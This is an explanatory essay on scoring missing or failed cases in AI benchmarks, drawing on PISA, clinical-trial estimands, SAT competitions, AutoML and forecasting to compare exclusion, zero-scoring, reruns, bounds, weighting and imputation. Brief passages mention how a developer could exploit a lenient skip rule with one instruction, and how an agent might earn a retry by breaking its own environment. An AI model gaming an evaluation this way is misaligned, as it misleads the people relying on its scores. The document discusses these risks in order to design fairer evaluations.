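Up to 2012, PISA counted both omitted questions and questions that a pupil didn't reach as wrong. Since 2015 it has still counted omitted questions as wrong, but it has treated unreached ones as if they had not been in the pupil's test, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. PISA does use the number of unreached questions as one of the predictors when it estimates ability.

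An example in the OECD's report shows how much the treatment of omitted questions can change a score. Of 857 pupils in one country, 10 didn't reach a certain maths question, 227 omitted it and 620 answered it. The answers earned 386.5 points, with half a point for some. The OECD leaves out the 10 pupils but counts the omissions as zero, so it divides by 847 and gets 45.6%. Dividing by all 857 would give 45.1%, and dividing by only the 620 who answered would give 62.3%.

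The 227 also did worse on the whole block than the pupils who tried the question and got it wrong, averaging 2.3 points against 2.9. The two other questions in the example have the same pattern, so these blanks were not random.

PISA's newer rule is safer for PISA than it would be for most AI benchmarks. Pupils get different sets of questions, so the OECD scores them with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, rather than averaging their marks. Leaving out a hard question therefore doesn't automatically raise a pupil's result. A benchmark that used the rule with a plain average would lack that protection. Most AI benchmarks also start each task separately, so a slow agent rarely leaves later tasks unreached. AOS-Bench is an exception because its tasks arrive in a queue, and it counts unclaimed tasks as zero.

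### How much the rule moves countries

In 2021, Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argued in *Science* that PISA scores mix up what pupils know with how they take tests. They used computer logs to separate accuracy, speed and the tendency to answer at all. *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), an announcement from Pohl's university, Freie Universität Berlin, explains that pupils in some countries work carefully and answer fewer questions, while those in others answer everything quickly and make more mistakes. The researchers propose a composite score with a stated weight for each of these aspects, and countries' rankings can change with the weights.

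*Taking PISA Seriously* (Akyol, Krishna and Wang, 2018) examined how pupils who made little effort affected their countries' rankings on the 2015 test, which has no consequences for pupils. The researchers replaced missing answers with estimates based on each pupil's other answers and on the answers of similarly skilled pupils. Portugal came 31st, but might have come 19th or 16th if its pupils had made every effort (Education Week, *If Students Aren't Trying on International Tests, Can We Still Compare Countries' Results?*, 2018). Sweden might have risen by up to 11 places and Norway by up to nine. Most countries at the very top and bottom would have moved little or not at all.

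These estimates assume that a pupil who leaves a question blank would have done as well on it as a similar pupil who answered. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, disputes this assumption and criticises the *Science* study for a related one. Robitzsch compared 11 ways of treating blanks, using the 2018 maths results of 45 countries. One, the Mislevy-Wu model, estimates from the data how strongly a blank suggests that the pupil didn't know the answer.

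| Country | Share of answers missing | Blanks count as wrong | Blanks ignored | Mislevy-Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 | 505.1 |
| Italy | 12.4% | 492.0 | 494.7 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 | 497.9 |

Ireland leads Sweden by 13 points if blanks count as wrong and trails by about one point if they are ignored. Ignoring blanks lowers Ireland's score because the average over all pupils is fixed at 500 and countries with more blanks rise. Nearly half of Sweden's blanks were questions that pupils hadn't reached. Ignoring only those, much as PISA has done since 2015, raises Sweden's score to 499.1.

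Across the 11 treatments, a country's best and worst ranks differed by 2.4 places on average. Six countries kept the same rank throughout, while Ireland ranged from 15th to 23rd. The average standard error of a country's score was 2.2 points, so a seven-point gain from a scoring rule is large.

The Mislevy-Wu model fitted the data best. In most countries, counting blanks as wrong also fitted better than the approach Robitzsch criticised, which assumes that blanks are unrelated to not knowing the answer once the model accounts for the pupil's ability and general tendency to answer. The link between blanks and not knowing was much stronger when pupils had to write their own answer than on multiple-choice questions.

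Robitzsch also simulated tests with 20% of the answers missing. When only wrong answers could go missing, the estimate of average ability was off by 0.004 if blanks were counted as wrong and by 0.203 if they were ignored. When being wrong did not itself make an answer more likely to go missing, the estimate was off by 0.268 if blanks were counted as wrong and by 0.064 if they were ignored. Neither rule is right in general, as the formulas for plain averages also showed.

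Robitzsch doesn't think the best-fitting statistical model should decide how skipped questions are scored, because a country could exploit a lenient rule by telling pupils to skip whatever they don't know. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI benchmarks, since a developer has a commercial reason to exploit such a rule and can do it with one instruction applied to every case.

### When a patient dies before the last measurement

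Medical statisticians have a stricter test for what counts as missing. ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies, wrote a guideline on this that took effect in the EU in July 2020. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) tells researchers to define the estimand before they design a trial, and to decide then how it treats "intercurrent events", which are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or whether it exists.

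Under the ICH E9(R1) guideline for clinical trials, a patient who stops taking a drug because of side effects has had an intercurrent event, while a patient who is well but misses the final visit has missing data. Trial designers handle the event by defining the trial's question more precisely, and the missing visit by using statistical methods. Benchmarks need the same distinction between an agent that gives up and a grader that crashes on finished work.

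The guideline describes five strategies, and a trial can use different ones for different events. The last column gives a rough benchmark equivalent for each strategy.

| Strategy | What researchers use | Possible benchmark equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The measurement, whether or not the event happened | Grade the final work even if a backup model took over |
| Hypothetical | The value the patient would have had without the event | Estimate the score without a time limit |
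| Composite variable | The event as part of the outcome | Count running out of time as a failure |
| While on treatment | Measurements up to the event | Grade the progress before a crash |
| Principal stratum | Only patients who would, or would not, have the event | Compare two systems on tasks that both would finish |

The hypothetical strategy needs the most justification. Researchers could use it to estimate how patients who quit because of side effects would have done if they had continued, but according to the guideline the answer probably wouldn't be useful, since being unable to tolerate a drug may be a sign that it won't help. Similarly, an evaluator who estimates what an agent would have scored with unlimited time should have a reason to think users would wait.

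When patients die before an outcome can be measured, statisticians call the problem truncation by death. If a trial measures quality of life after a year, a patient who dies in the sixth month has no twelve-month value, so better record-keeping could not have found one. The European Medicines Agency's text therefore advises that measurements after death should not generally count as missing data. Rubin's three kinds of missing data don't help here, since they all assume that a value exists.

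Leaving patients who died out of a trial's quality-of-life average can make a good drug look harmful. Suppose 60 of 100 untreated patients survive, with an average quality of life of 70 out of 100. Among 100 similar patients on the drug, the 60 who would have survived anyway average 75. The drug also saves 30 very ill patients, who average 40. The survivors' average is 63.3 with the drug and 70 without it, although the drug made nobody worse off.

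Entering zero for the dead gives 57 with the drug and 42 without it. That puts the drug ahead, but the zero is a judgement about how bad death is compared with the worst life that the questionnaire can describe. The judgement can decide which of two drugs wins:

| Value entered for death | Drug C: 80 survive, averaging 60 | Drug D: 70 survive, averaging 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| −50 | 38.0 | 35.4 |

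Drug C wins if death is assigned any value worse than −24, and more data won't settle what that value should be. A low value is easier to defend for some measures. The guideline gives the example of physical functioning, where researchers can assign patients who die a value that reflects their inability to function.

Researchers can avoid choosing a number by studying only the patients who would survive with or without the drug. In the example, the drug improves these 60 patients' quality of life by 5 points. But each patient gets only one of the two treatments, so researchers can't tell which of the 90 survivors in the drug group are among the 60. Comparing all actual survivors mixes the drug's effect with differences between the patients, as the figure of 63.3 shows.

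Evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers here, because they can give both systems the same task and repeat it to see, at least roughly, which tasks both finish. Comparing the systems on only those tasks is fair for those tasks, but it leaves out any task that only one system can finish. This approach suits measures that exist only for finished work, such as the running speed of a correct program. In a pass-or-fail test, an unfinished task naturally counts as a fail, because the user didn't get the work.

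The guideline hasn't settled which events a trial must plan for. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a working group's list of points that need clarification, notes that there is no consensus on whether to choose events by how likely they are or by how much they matter clinically. Benchmark authors face the same choice when they decide which rare failures to list in advance.

### Charging a solver for running out of time

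A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Solving a formula can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to years, so every competition needs a time limit. A solver that reaches the limit has no recorded running time for that formula, but the organisers know it needed longer than the limit.

In the main track of the annual SAT Competition, solvers have 5,000 seconds for each of 300 to 600 problems, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks*. The ranking uses PAR-2 (penalised average runtime), which averages a solver's runtimes, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. PAR10, a harsher variant, counts each one as ten times the limit.

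Suppose solver A solves 8 of 10 problems in 100 seconds each, and solver B solves 9 in 1,500 seconds each. The table shows their average times under several rules, and lower is better.

| Charge for an unsolved problem | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| None, leaving the problem out | 100 | 1,500 |
| 0 seconds | 80 | 1,350 |
| 5,000 seconds, the limit | 1,080 | 1,850 |
| 10,000 seconds (PAR2) | 2,080 | 2,350 |
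| 50,000 seconds (PAR10) | 10,080 | 6,350 |

A wins under PAR2 and B wins under PAR10. They tie when the penalty for an unsolved problem is 2.54 times the time limit, so choosing between 2 and 10 means deciding how much speed should count relative to solving one more problem. If the multiplier is larger than the number of problems, the solver that solves more always wins and speed only breaks ties. PAR10 doesn't guarantee this with 300 problems.

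A solver can't improve its PAR2 score by giving up early, because an unsolved problem adds more time to the score than the slowest solved one. Leaving unsolved problems out would remove this protection, and counting them as 0 seconds would treat each failure as an instant solution. The method also works well for benchmarks that measure an agent's time or cost per completed task. It makes less sense after a server failure, because a run that stopped after ten seconds isn't evidence that the agent was slow. It isn't needed for pass-or-fail scores, which already have a lowest value.

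### The AutoML Benchmark's constant predictor

*AMLB* (2022), the paper on the AutoML Benchmark, compares software that builds prediction models automatically, using 71 classification and 33 regression tasks. The programs sometimes crash or run far past their time limit, more often on large datasets and on those where some classes are rare. Leaving out the failures would therefore reward programs for failing on difficult data. Replacing a missing score with the program's average on other parts of the same task would have the same problem, and would be impossible if the program failed on every part.

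The benchmark's developers considered replacing each failed result with that of a random forest, a standard method that a program could use as a fallback. They rejected the idea because training a random forest on a large dataset takes considerable time, and the failed program would have been credited with the result without spending that time. Many crashes were also so severe that the program couldn't have switched to a fallback.

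They use a constant predictor instead, which ignores the data about each item and always gives the same answer, such as the average house price or the overall share of customers who leave. They call this "a very penalizing imputation strategy" but consider it fair to programs that don't crash.

The choice matters even more on the benchmark's normalised scale, where 0 is the random forest's result and 1 is the best result observed. Suppose the random forest scores 0.85 on a task, the best program 0.90 and the constant predictor 0.50. A failed run, which receives the constant predictor's score, then gets (0.50 − 0.85) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85), or −7. Recording it as 0 on the normalised scale would have given it the random forest's result, which the developers wanted to avoid.

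A few scores of −7 could dominate an average, so the main comparison ranks the programs on each task and averages the ranks. This limits the effect of a failure to that of last place on the task, but it also makes a narrow win count as much as a wide one.

Under this rule, a few bugs can account for hundreds of penalties. One version of a program called MLJAR had 284 errors from bugs in its own code, almost all caused by three faults. The rule also leaves room for discretion. The developers made an exception for one error in another program, AutoGluon, because a newer release had already fixed it. Anyone who adopts a strict rule for AI systems will get similar requests for exceptions, and will find it easier to be consistent if they write down the exceptions before they know the results.

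The AutoML rule gives a failed run the constant predictor's score, and many AI benchmarks have a simple equivalent of that predictor. On a coding test, it is a submission that changes nothing, which normally scores 0, so a failed run would count as zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, always answering "A" would earn about 25%, and a failed run would get the same score.

### Forecasters who skip the hard targets

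Teams that predict epidemics often leave gaps too. A team may forecast deaths but not cases, or miss a weekly deadline. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the R package scoringutils, advises users to first find out which forecasts are missing and why. They can then either filter the scores, so that all models are compared on the same targets, or fill the gaps.

Suppose four models forecast an easy target and a hard one, and a lower score is better. Model X skips the hard target.

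| Model | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | None |
| Y | 1 | 8 |
| Baseline | 3 | 16 |
| Z | 4 | 18 |

A plain average of the forecasts that each model made puts X first, at 2, even though Y beat it on the only target they share. The package's options give different results:

| Treatment of the missing forecast | X's average | X's place |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of X's average | 2 | 1st |
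| Keep only the easy target for everyone | 2 | 2nd |
| Enter the other models' average, 14 | 8 | 2nd |
| Enter the baseline's score, 16 | 9 | 2nd |
| Enter the worst score, 18 | 10 | 3rd |

The last three options all use scores from the same hard target, so they allow for its difficulty. This is better than one fixed penalty for every task, and a benchmark author can easily copy it. But the value filled in for a missing score may depend on who else took part. If Z had not taken part, the worst score would have been 16 and X would have stayed second. The guide calls the baseline's score a reasonable default where a suitable baseline exists, but says the choice of baseline needs more research.

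Users can also keep each target that a minimum share of models covered. In the guide's example, a minimum of 75% keeps every target, because three of the four models forecast cases and at least three forecast deaths. The models' averages then still cover different targets, so the user also has to fill the remaining gaps. The package marks each filled score. It can also enter "NA" ("not available") in a gap, which makes the average unavailable and shows that a score is missing.

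For pairwise comparisons, the package compares each two models on the targets that both forecast. This uses more of the data than keeping only the targets that every model covered. The comparisons may not add up to a ranking, however:

| Target | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None |
| 3 | None | 1 | 2 |

A beats B on target 2, B beats C on target 3, and C beats A on target 1. The same cycle can occur among AI systems that crash on different tasks. Evaluators can often break it by rerunning the missing tasks, but an epidemic forecaster who missed a deadline can't make an honest forecast once the outcome is known.

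## What can be done besides excluding and zero-scoring?

An evaluator can rerun a failed case, calculate how much the missing scores could matter, compare systems only on cases where they all have scores, or estimate the missing scores. Of these, only rerunning produces a real score.

### Running failed cases again

Rerunning a case works well after a failure unrelated to the system being tested. It biases the score when the decision to rerun depends on how the system was doing.

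Suppose a system passes 60% of its runs, and an evaluator repeats every failed run once and keeps the second result. The expected score rises to 60% + 40% × 60%, or 84%, and a third attempt would raise it to 93.6%. Few evaluators would do this openly, but a milder version is easy to do by accident. An evaluator might search the logs of failed runs for signs of a slow server, find them in one failure out of ten, and rerun those failures. That adds 40% × 10% × 60%, or 2.4 points. The logs of successful runs may well contain the same signs, but nobody checked them. Repeating a random tenth of all runs would leave the expected score at 60%.

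*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) allows a run to be repeated only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score. The benchmark tests how an AI agent handles reports from helper agents that arrive while it is still working. Nine agents each attempt 200 tasks three times in each of two modes, which gives 600 runs per agent in each mode. A repeat uses the same task, model and settings and replaces the original run, so the denominator stays at 600. The researchers never repeat a run because its score was low, and they never pick the best of several valid attempts. They score a run that exhausts its budget as usual. They never count a missing score as zero, and they report any incomplete average with the number of tasks and runs it covers.

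Some of the faults were in runs that already had scores, so rerunning only the unscored runs would have missed them. When people checked 405 runs, they agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.6% of the items, and every disagreement came from an infrastructure failure. Zeng and colleagues fixed the faults and repeated the affected runs.

Reruns were a large part of the work on Accelerate Bench, a benchmark on speeding up scientific software. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on each of 32 tasks in version 1.0, for a total of 768 scored runs. The table shows most of the runs they didn't score.

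| Reason for not scoring the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| API failure that persisted through every retry | 215 |
| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Error of unknown origin | 4 |
| Verifier (the grader) failed or left no result | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |

When an API or infrastructure failure stopped a run, the researchers replaced it with a new or resumed one. They kept the scores of runs that timed out or ran out of memory, because they count both as the agent's failure.

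The 65 valid runs in the last row show why the rule for choosing among runs matters. Keeping the most recent runs could inflate a result if someone kept rerunning until the score was good. Liu and colleagues scheduled their runs based on coverage and API availability, not scores. Under the stricter rule in Version 1.1, they designate the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is.

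### Which failures qualify for a rerun?

Evaluators disagree about which failures are the agent's responsibility. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), in which agents write prediction programs, treats a script killed at the memory limit as an infrastructure failure and retries it. Accelerate Bench would score the same event as a failure. Anthropic's experiment with memory limits supports the stricter rule, since some models ran out of memory because of their own choices.

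*InfraBench* (2026), a set of 12 tasks on running computer infrastructure, treats failures differently depending on whether the agent has started work. The evaluators retry anything that fails before that point and score everything that happens after it, "so an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the agent does so much damage that the grader can't run, they score the attempt as zero and list it as uncovered in the report. This rule is easy to apply, but an outage halfway through a task would presumably count against the agent too.

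An evaluator who reruns only the cases interrupted by genuine faults can still bias the score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of agents that play 25 puzzle games, points out that struggling agents take longer and so are exposed to faults for more time. Suppose an agent wins half its games, a win takes 5 hours, a loss takes 20, and each hour carries a 2% risk of a fault. About 90% of the wins but only 67% of the losses finish without a fault. If the evaluator repeats each interrupted game until one attempt finishes, the agent's expected win rate is 57.5% instead of 50%.

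The researchers' policy was to discard and repeat all 25 games if any one of them had a fault they couldn't recover from. This stops anyone from choosing which results to keep, but it doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because a set with several long games in which the AI struggles is more likely to have a fault and be discarded. If faults occur independently in each game, repeating whole sets gives the same 57.5% on average as repeating single games. The researchers had to apply the policy only once, after a computer restarted, so the effect on their results is probably small.

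Resuming the interrupted run is better where the software allows it, because the agent keeps its progress and any problems it had run into. The puzzle-game study resumes runs after recoverable faults. Liu and colleagues also resumed some runs, but gave each one a fresh eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 resumed runs, 10 took more than eight hours in total.

Sometimes every rerun also fails. *ThunderSync* (2026), which tests a faster way of training agents, then keeps the task in the denominator and leaves the whole benchmark result incomplete. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of the written skills that agents can consult, reports the affected combination of task, model and settings as "not comparable". Both rules avoid inventing a score, but one persistent fault may leave readers without a result.

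### Worst-case bounds and the tipping point

When rerunning is impossible, an evaluator can at least calculate how far the missing scores could move the average. Let L and U be the lowest and highest scores on the scale. Entering L for every missing score, and then U, gives the worst-case bounds:

lowest average = (1 − u)m + uL

highest average = (1 − u)m + uU

On a pass-or-fail scale, L is 0 and U is 1, so the lower bound is the zero-scored average and the distance between the bounds is u, the unscorable share. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a work on decisions with incomplete evidence, traces this approach to a 1989 paper by Manski and recommends the bounds as a starting point because they require no assumptions about why the data are missing. The bounds can only be calculated if the scale has a lowest and a highest possible score.

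In the earlier example, system A passed 63 of its 90 scored tasks and had 10 missing, so it lies between 63% and 73%. B, at 66%, falls inside that range. The pass rate on the missing tasks at which the two systems tie is the tipping point:

tipping point = (B's average − A's lower bound) ÷ u = (66% − 63%) ÷ 0.1 = 30%

A therefore leads only if it would have passed more than 3 of the 10 missing tasks. It passed 70% of the other tasks, but how likely it is to have passed more than 3 of these depends on why the scores are missing.

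The same calculation can be applied to a real case, Accelerate Bench 1.1. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs because it flagged them as cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues count those runs as zero, which gives Opus a score of 59.4%, against 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The score is the share of running time that the agent saves, so Opus's upper bound is 68.8%, just above Sonnet's score. To match Sonnet, Opus would have had to save an average of 85% of the running time on the three stopped tasks, which means making each program about 6.8 times as fast. It saved 65.6% on its other 29 tasks, so Sonnet would probably have stayed ahead.

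If both systems have missing scores, their uncertainties add up when we compare them. Suppose B passed 66 of 95 scored tasks and had 5 missing. Its pass rate on all 100 tasks would be between 66% and 71%, and A's lead could be anything from −8 to +7 points.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) applied such bounds to 270 comparisons. They asked nine models to predict how 430 people had answered survey questions, and tested whether more information about each person improved the predictions. Their main analysis used only questions that a model had answered validly under both conditions, and 117 of the 270 differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. They then included all the questions and let the error on each missing answer take any value from 0 to 1, choosing values that favoured each condition in turn. They also allowed for chance variation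 in who was sampled. Fifteen of the 117 differences became uncertain.

One of the 15 concerns Mistral's model, whose predictions seemed to get worse when it also received each person's earlier answers and a summary of how they described themselves. The missing answers alone couldn't reverse that result, since the bounds on the increase in error were 0.008 and 0.019, both above zero. When Chidichimo and colleagues added sampling error, the range widened to −0.005 to 0.032, which includes zero, so an evaluator who considered only one kind of uncertainty would have been too confident.

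Bounds become less useful as more scores go missing. In MIRROR, the benchmark of whether models know their own limits, Wang measured how much one change to the test conditions reduced a failure rate in subjects where the models were weak. In part of the data, 28% of the API results were missing. The reduction was 72.9% with missing results excluded and 55.5% with them counted as incorrect. Every estimate showed a reduction, but allowing for a moderate degree of informative missingness, it could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%.

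Extra measurements can narrow the range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses ratings from an AI model, which are available even where the real outcome is missing. The ratings can be inaccurate, but they must be related to the outcome and, once the outcome is taken into account, unrelated to whether it is missing. In a partly simulated experiment with customer-service data, the ratings made the average range about 89% narrower. An evaluator whose grader crashed could try this by asking a second model to rate all the work, but the method would fail if whatever crashed the grader also influenced the second model's ratings. It can't help with blank replies, because there is nothing to rate.

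### Comparing systems on a common set

A comparison between two systems doesn't always need every missing score. The evaluator can use only the common set, the cases on which every compared system has a valid score. Huang has a procedure for comparing two AI agents that makes this restriction explicit:

1. State which tasks the comparison is about and in what proportions, who or what grades them, and how large a lead has to be to matter. Huang uses two percentage points unless there is a reason to choose another margin.
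2. Divide the tasks into groups, such as software projects, and find the groups in which both agents have runs. If the stated mix includes any other group, either call the comparison "unsupported" or narrow the question.
3. Multiply each agent's success rate in each remaining group by the group's share of the mix, and add up the results.
4. Calculate the difference between the agents and its uncertainty range.
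5. Name a winner only if the range excludes zero and the lead reaches the margin.

The procedure also includes checks on whether another grader or another mix of tasks would change the winner.

One option is to drop a group of tasks for every agent when any agent has no runs on it, though this changes what the scores mean. In AgentRewardBench, Llama 3.3 has no runs on the visual web tasks, so Huang dropped that group for all four agents and gave the other three groups equal weight.

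| Agent | All its runs | Three shared groups, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.1% | 15.4% |

The order stays the same, but Claude's lead over GPT-4o grows from 1.1 to 2.4 points. GPT-4o had the highest success rate on the visual tasks, so the new comparison omits one of its strengths. Someone who needs an agent for visual websites would learn little from the second column. Some of the fall in scores also comes from the equal weights. Llama had no visual runs, so the weights account for its entire drop of 2.7 points.

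A common set also shrinks quickly as more systems join. If 18 models each lack 5% of their scores, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 40% of the cases have a score from every model. Real gaps often cluster, which preserves more of the set. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, is missing 1.15% of its outputs, all from three models. Its main scores average the available outputs. When its developers used only the scenarios that all 18 models had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the top and bottom stayed the same. Each of the seven stayed within the uncertainty range already published for its rank.

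Comparing systems only on the cases scored for all of them can still hide one system's failures, as it did in Sonar's test of chatbot memory. This method is suitable when the missing scores weren't caused by any system's performance.

### Giving more weight to cases like the missing ones

An evaluator who wants to keep the original mix of tasks can let some scored cases stand in for the missing ones. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving each scored case a weight of 1 ÷ q, where q is the probability that a case of its kind gets a score:

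weighted average = sum of (score ÷ q) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ q)

Both sums cover only the scored cases. Suppose a benchmark has 60 short tasks and 40 long ones, and the long ones time out more often.

| | Planned | Scored | Passed | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 60 | 48 | 36 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Long tasks | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Exclusion gives 41 of 68, or 60.3%. With weighting, the passes total 36 × 1.25 + 5 × 2 = 55 out of 100, or 55%. That is correct if the missing tasks of each length would have passed at the same rate as the scored ones. If all 20 missing long tasks would have failed, the full mean would be 50%, but weighting would still give 55%.

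With two groups, this is the same as weighting each group's average by its planned size. It is more useful when several features matter at once, such as length, subject and time of day, because the evaluator can estimate q for each case with a statistical model. The estimates are reliable only if that model is right and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of getting a score. If only 1 of 50 long tasks has a score, that task has a weight of 50 and can dominate the result.

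*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes two alternatives for studies in which people review only some of a system's answers. The first predicts the missing human ratings from an AI judge's ratings, which are available for every answer. This requires a correct model of how the two kinds of rating are related. The second, a doubly robust estimate, combines prediction with weighting and is valid if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) studies this estimate for long conversations, where ratings from the same conversation aren't independent.

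None of these methods can fix informative missingness by itself. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tests one such correction in simulated consumer surveys. Its 95% uncertainty ranges contained the true value 95.1% of the time when missing answers depended only on recorded traits, but in none of 1,000 simulations when people's unrecorded answers influenced whether they responded.

A weighted result can therefore match the unweighted one and still be wrong. In MIRROR, weighting and exclusion both gave a 72.9% reduction in the failure rate, which shows only that adjusting for the recorded features made no difference. Wang also reported a much wider range, which allows for causes that those features don't capture.

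### Filling in the missing scores

Imputation replaces a missing score with an estimate. Zero-scoring is a crude form of imputation, and exclusion is effectively one too, because it gives the same average as filling each gap with the system's average on its scored cases.

A single estimate for each gap makes the result look too precise, since the software then treats guesses as data. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gaps several times with random draws from a statistical model. Suppose five sets of draws give system A 7, 5, 8, 6 and 9 passes on its 10 missing tasks. Its five completed scores are 70%, 68%, 71%, 69% and 72%, and their average is 70%. Rubin's rules, the standard way to combine them, give

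squared standard error = average squared standard error + (1 + 1 ÷ M) × variance between the M scores

With M = 5, the standard error is 4.9 points. An evaluator who filled the gaps once, with 7 passes, and treated those results as real would report 4.6 points.

The 70% is no better than the result of exclusion, because these draws use only A's overall pass rate. Multiple imputation helps when the imputation model can also use other information, such as each task's length or type. It assumes that, among tasks that are similar in those respects, missing scores follow the same pattern as recorded ones. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) combined it with weighting in a study of how 189 people prepare for disasters. For people with a few isolated gaps, the researchers imputed five sets of answers. They excluded people who had left at least half of a block of questions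 blank, and gave more weight to similar people who remained.

Benchmarks have a source of information that many surveys lack, because several systems usually attempt the same tasks. An item-response model uses their results to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. In the simplest version,

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If A has an ability of 1 and its 10 missing tasks have a difficulty of 2, it has a 27% chance of passing each one. Its estimated full score is 63% + 2.7%, or 65.7%, just below B's 66%. Excluding the missing tasks would give A 70% because it ignores how hard they are.

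This method needs scores from enough other systems on the same tasks. It also assumes that systems find roughly the same tasks hard, so it would underestimate a system that is unusually good at the missing ones. It doesn't account for crashes that happen because a system was about to fail, unless the evaluator adds a model of how crashes happen. The software can also fail, as when Qu and colleagues simulated complex patterns of missing scores and the standard item-response package mirt returned no estimate.

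*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) fills in missing scores. Its tests of 18 models left 47,521 of about 1.1 million scores missing, or 4.3%. For 12 of the models, it estimates the missing scores with a neural network that learns from the pattern of recorded scores. The other six models were set aside for testing and had no such estimates, so it replaces their missing scores with each model's own average, which gives the same result as leaving those scores out of the average.

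Some researchers predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks it has never taken. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying numbers per model account for most of the pattern. The published scores are not fully comparable, though, because a change of evaluation software alone can move a result by more than five points. Such predictions are useful for deciding which tests to run next, but in a ranking they would give a system credit for benchmarks it hasn't taken.

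### Filling gaps in rankings

In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) fill gaps in the rankings instead of estimating the missing scores. Their method is for systems that have no result on an entire task, for example because running it would cost too much.

Suppose A beats B on a task and C has no result. C could have come first, second or third, and the method treats all three possibilities as equally likely. It then applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each system a point for every rival it beats.

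| Possible order | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The evaluator adds up each system's average points across all tasks and ranks the systems by total. Listing every possible order becomes impractical with more than about ten systems, so Himmi and colleagues derived a formula that gives the same result without listing them.

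The method needs only the order of the systems on each task, so it can combine measures with very different scales, such as accuracy and speed. It was tested by removing scores at random from real benchmarks and checking how closely each new ranking matched the one from the complete data. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, the rank correlation was more than 10 points higher than for plain averages of the available scores.

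However, results removed at random are the easiest case for this method. A system without a result gets the average number of points for the task, as C does here, so missing a task lowers a strong system's score and raises a weak one's. If C had no result on any task where it would have come last, it would get one point for each instead of none. The method is safer when results are missing because of cost or access than when they are missing because of crashes or refusals.

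### Publishing coverage with the score

An evaluator can also leave the choice of average to the reader. If a system has S scored cases out of N planned ones and its scores add up to P, then

P ÷ N = (S ÷ N) × (P ÷ S)

The zero-scored average equals coverage times the exclusion score. For system A, 90% × 70% = 63%. The published results for Claude Opus 5.5 also fit, since 29 ÷ 32 × 65.6% is 59.4%. If a report publishes coverage with either average, readers can therefore calculate the other.

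This works only if every case has equal weight and the zero is on the same scale as the scores. It can fail with repeated runs. In the earlier example with two tasks, one had a pass and an unscored run and the other had two fails. Inspect's default average is 50% and the coverage is 75%, so their product is 37.5%, but the zero-scored average is 25%. The equation does hold if the runs are pooled, since 75% × 33.3% = 25%.

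Coverage alone also doesn't show whether the missing cases were blank replies or grader crashes. If A's report also lists 6 blank replies and 4 grader crashes, a reader can count the blanks as zero and leave out the crashes, which gives 63 of 96, or 65.6%. The table lists what a report should disclose so that readers can make such calculations.

| What to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
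|---|---|
| Numbers of planned and scored cases, for each system and category | Calculate coverage and choose the denominator |
| Sum of the scores, or the average and its denominator | Recover the numerator |
| Number of unscorable cases by cause, and how each cause counted | Apply a different rule to each cause |
| Limits and direction of the scale, and any baseline or reference score | Calculate worst-case bounds and see what a 0 means |
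| How repeats and categories combine into the average | Reproduce the weights |
| Number of reruns, the reason for each, and the replaced results | Check for selective reruns |
| Names of the tasks left out | Run them, or build a common set |
| Status and score of every run, with missing scores left empty | Recompute everything above |

Some evaluators also withhold results when coverage is too low. For most of their estimates, Chidichimo and colleagues require at least 90% of answers to be valid, both overall and for each question. They don't treat that threshold as a guarantee, and at 90% coverage the worst-case bounds on a score from 0 to 1 are still 0.1 apart.

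The file with every run is the most useful item because it lets readers try rules the evaluator never considered. It needs to include the failures. Liu and colleagues say they release every run, including the failed and replaced ones. *SlopBench* has public outputs and a public scoring program that reproduces its automatic scores exactly, and its developers plan to record failed calls in future runs.
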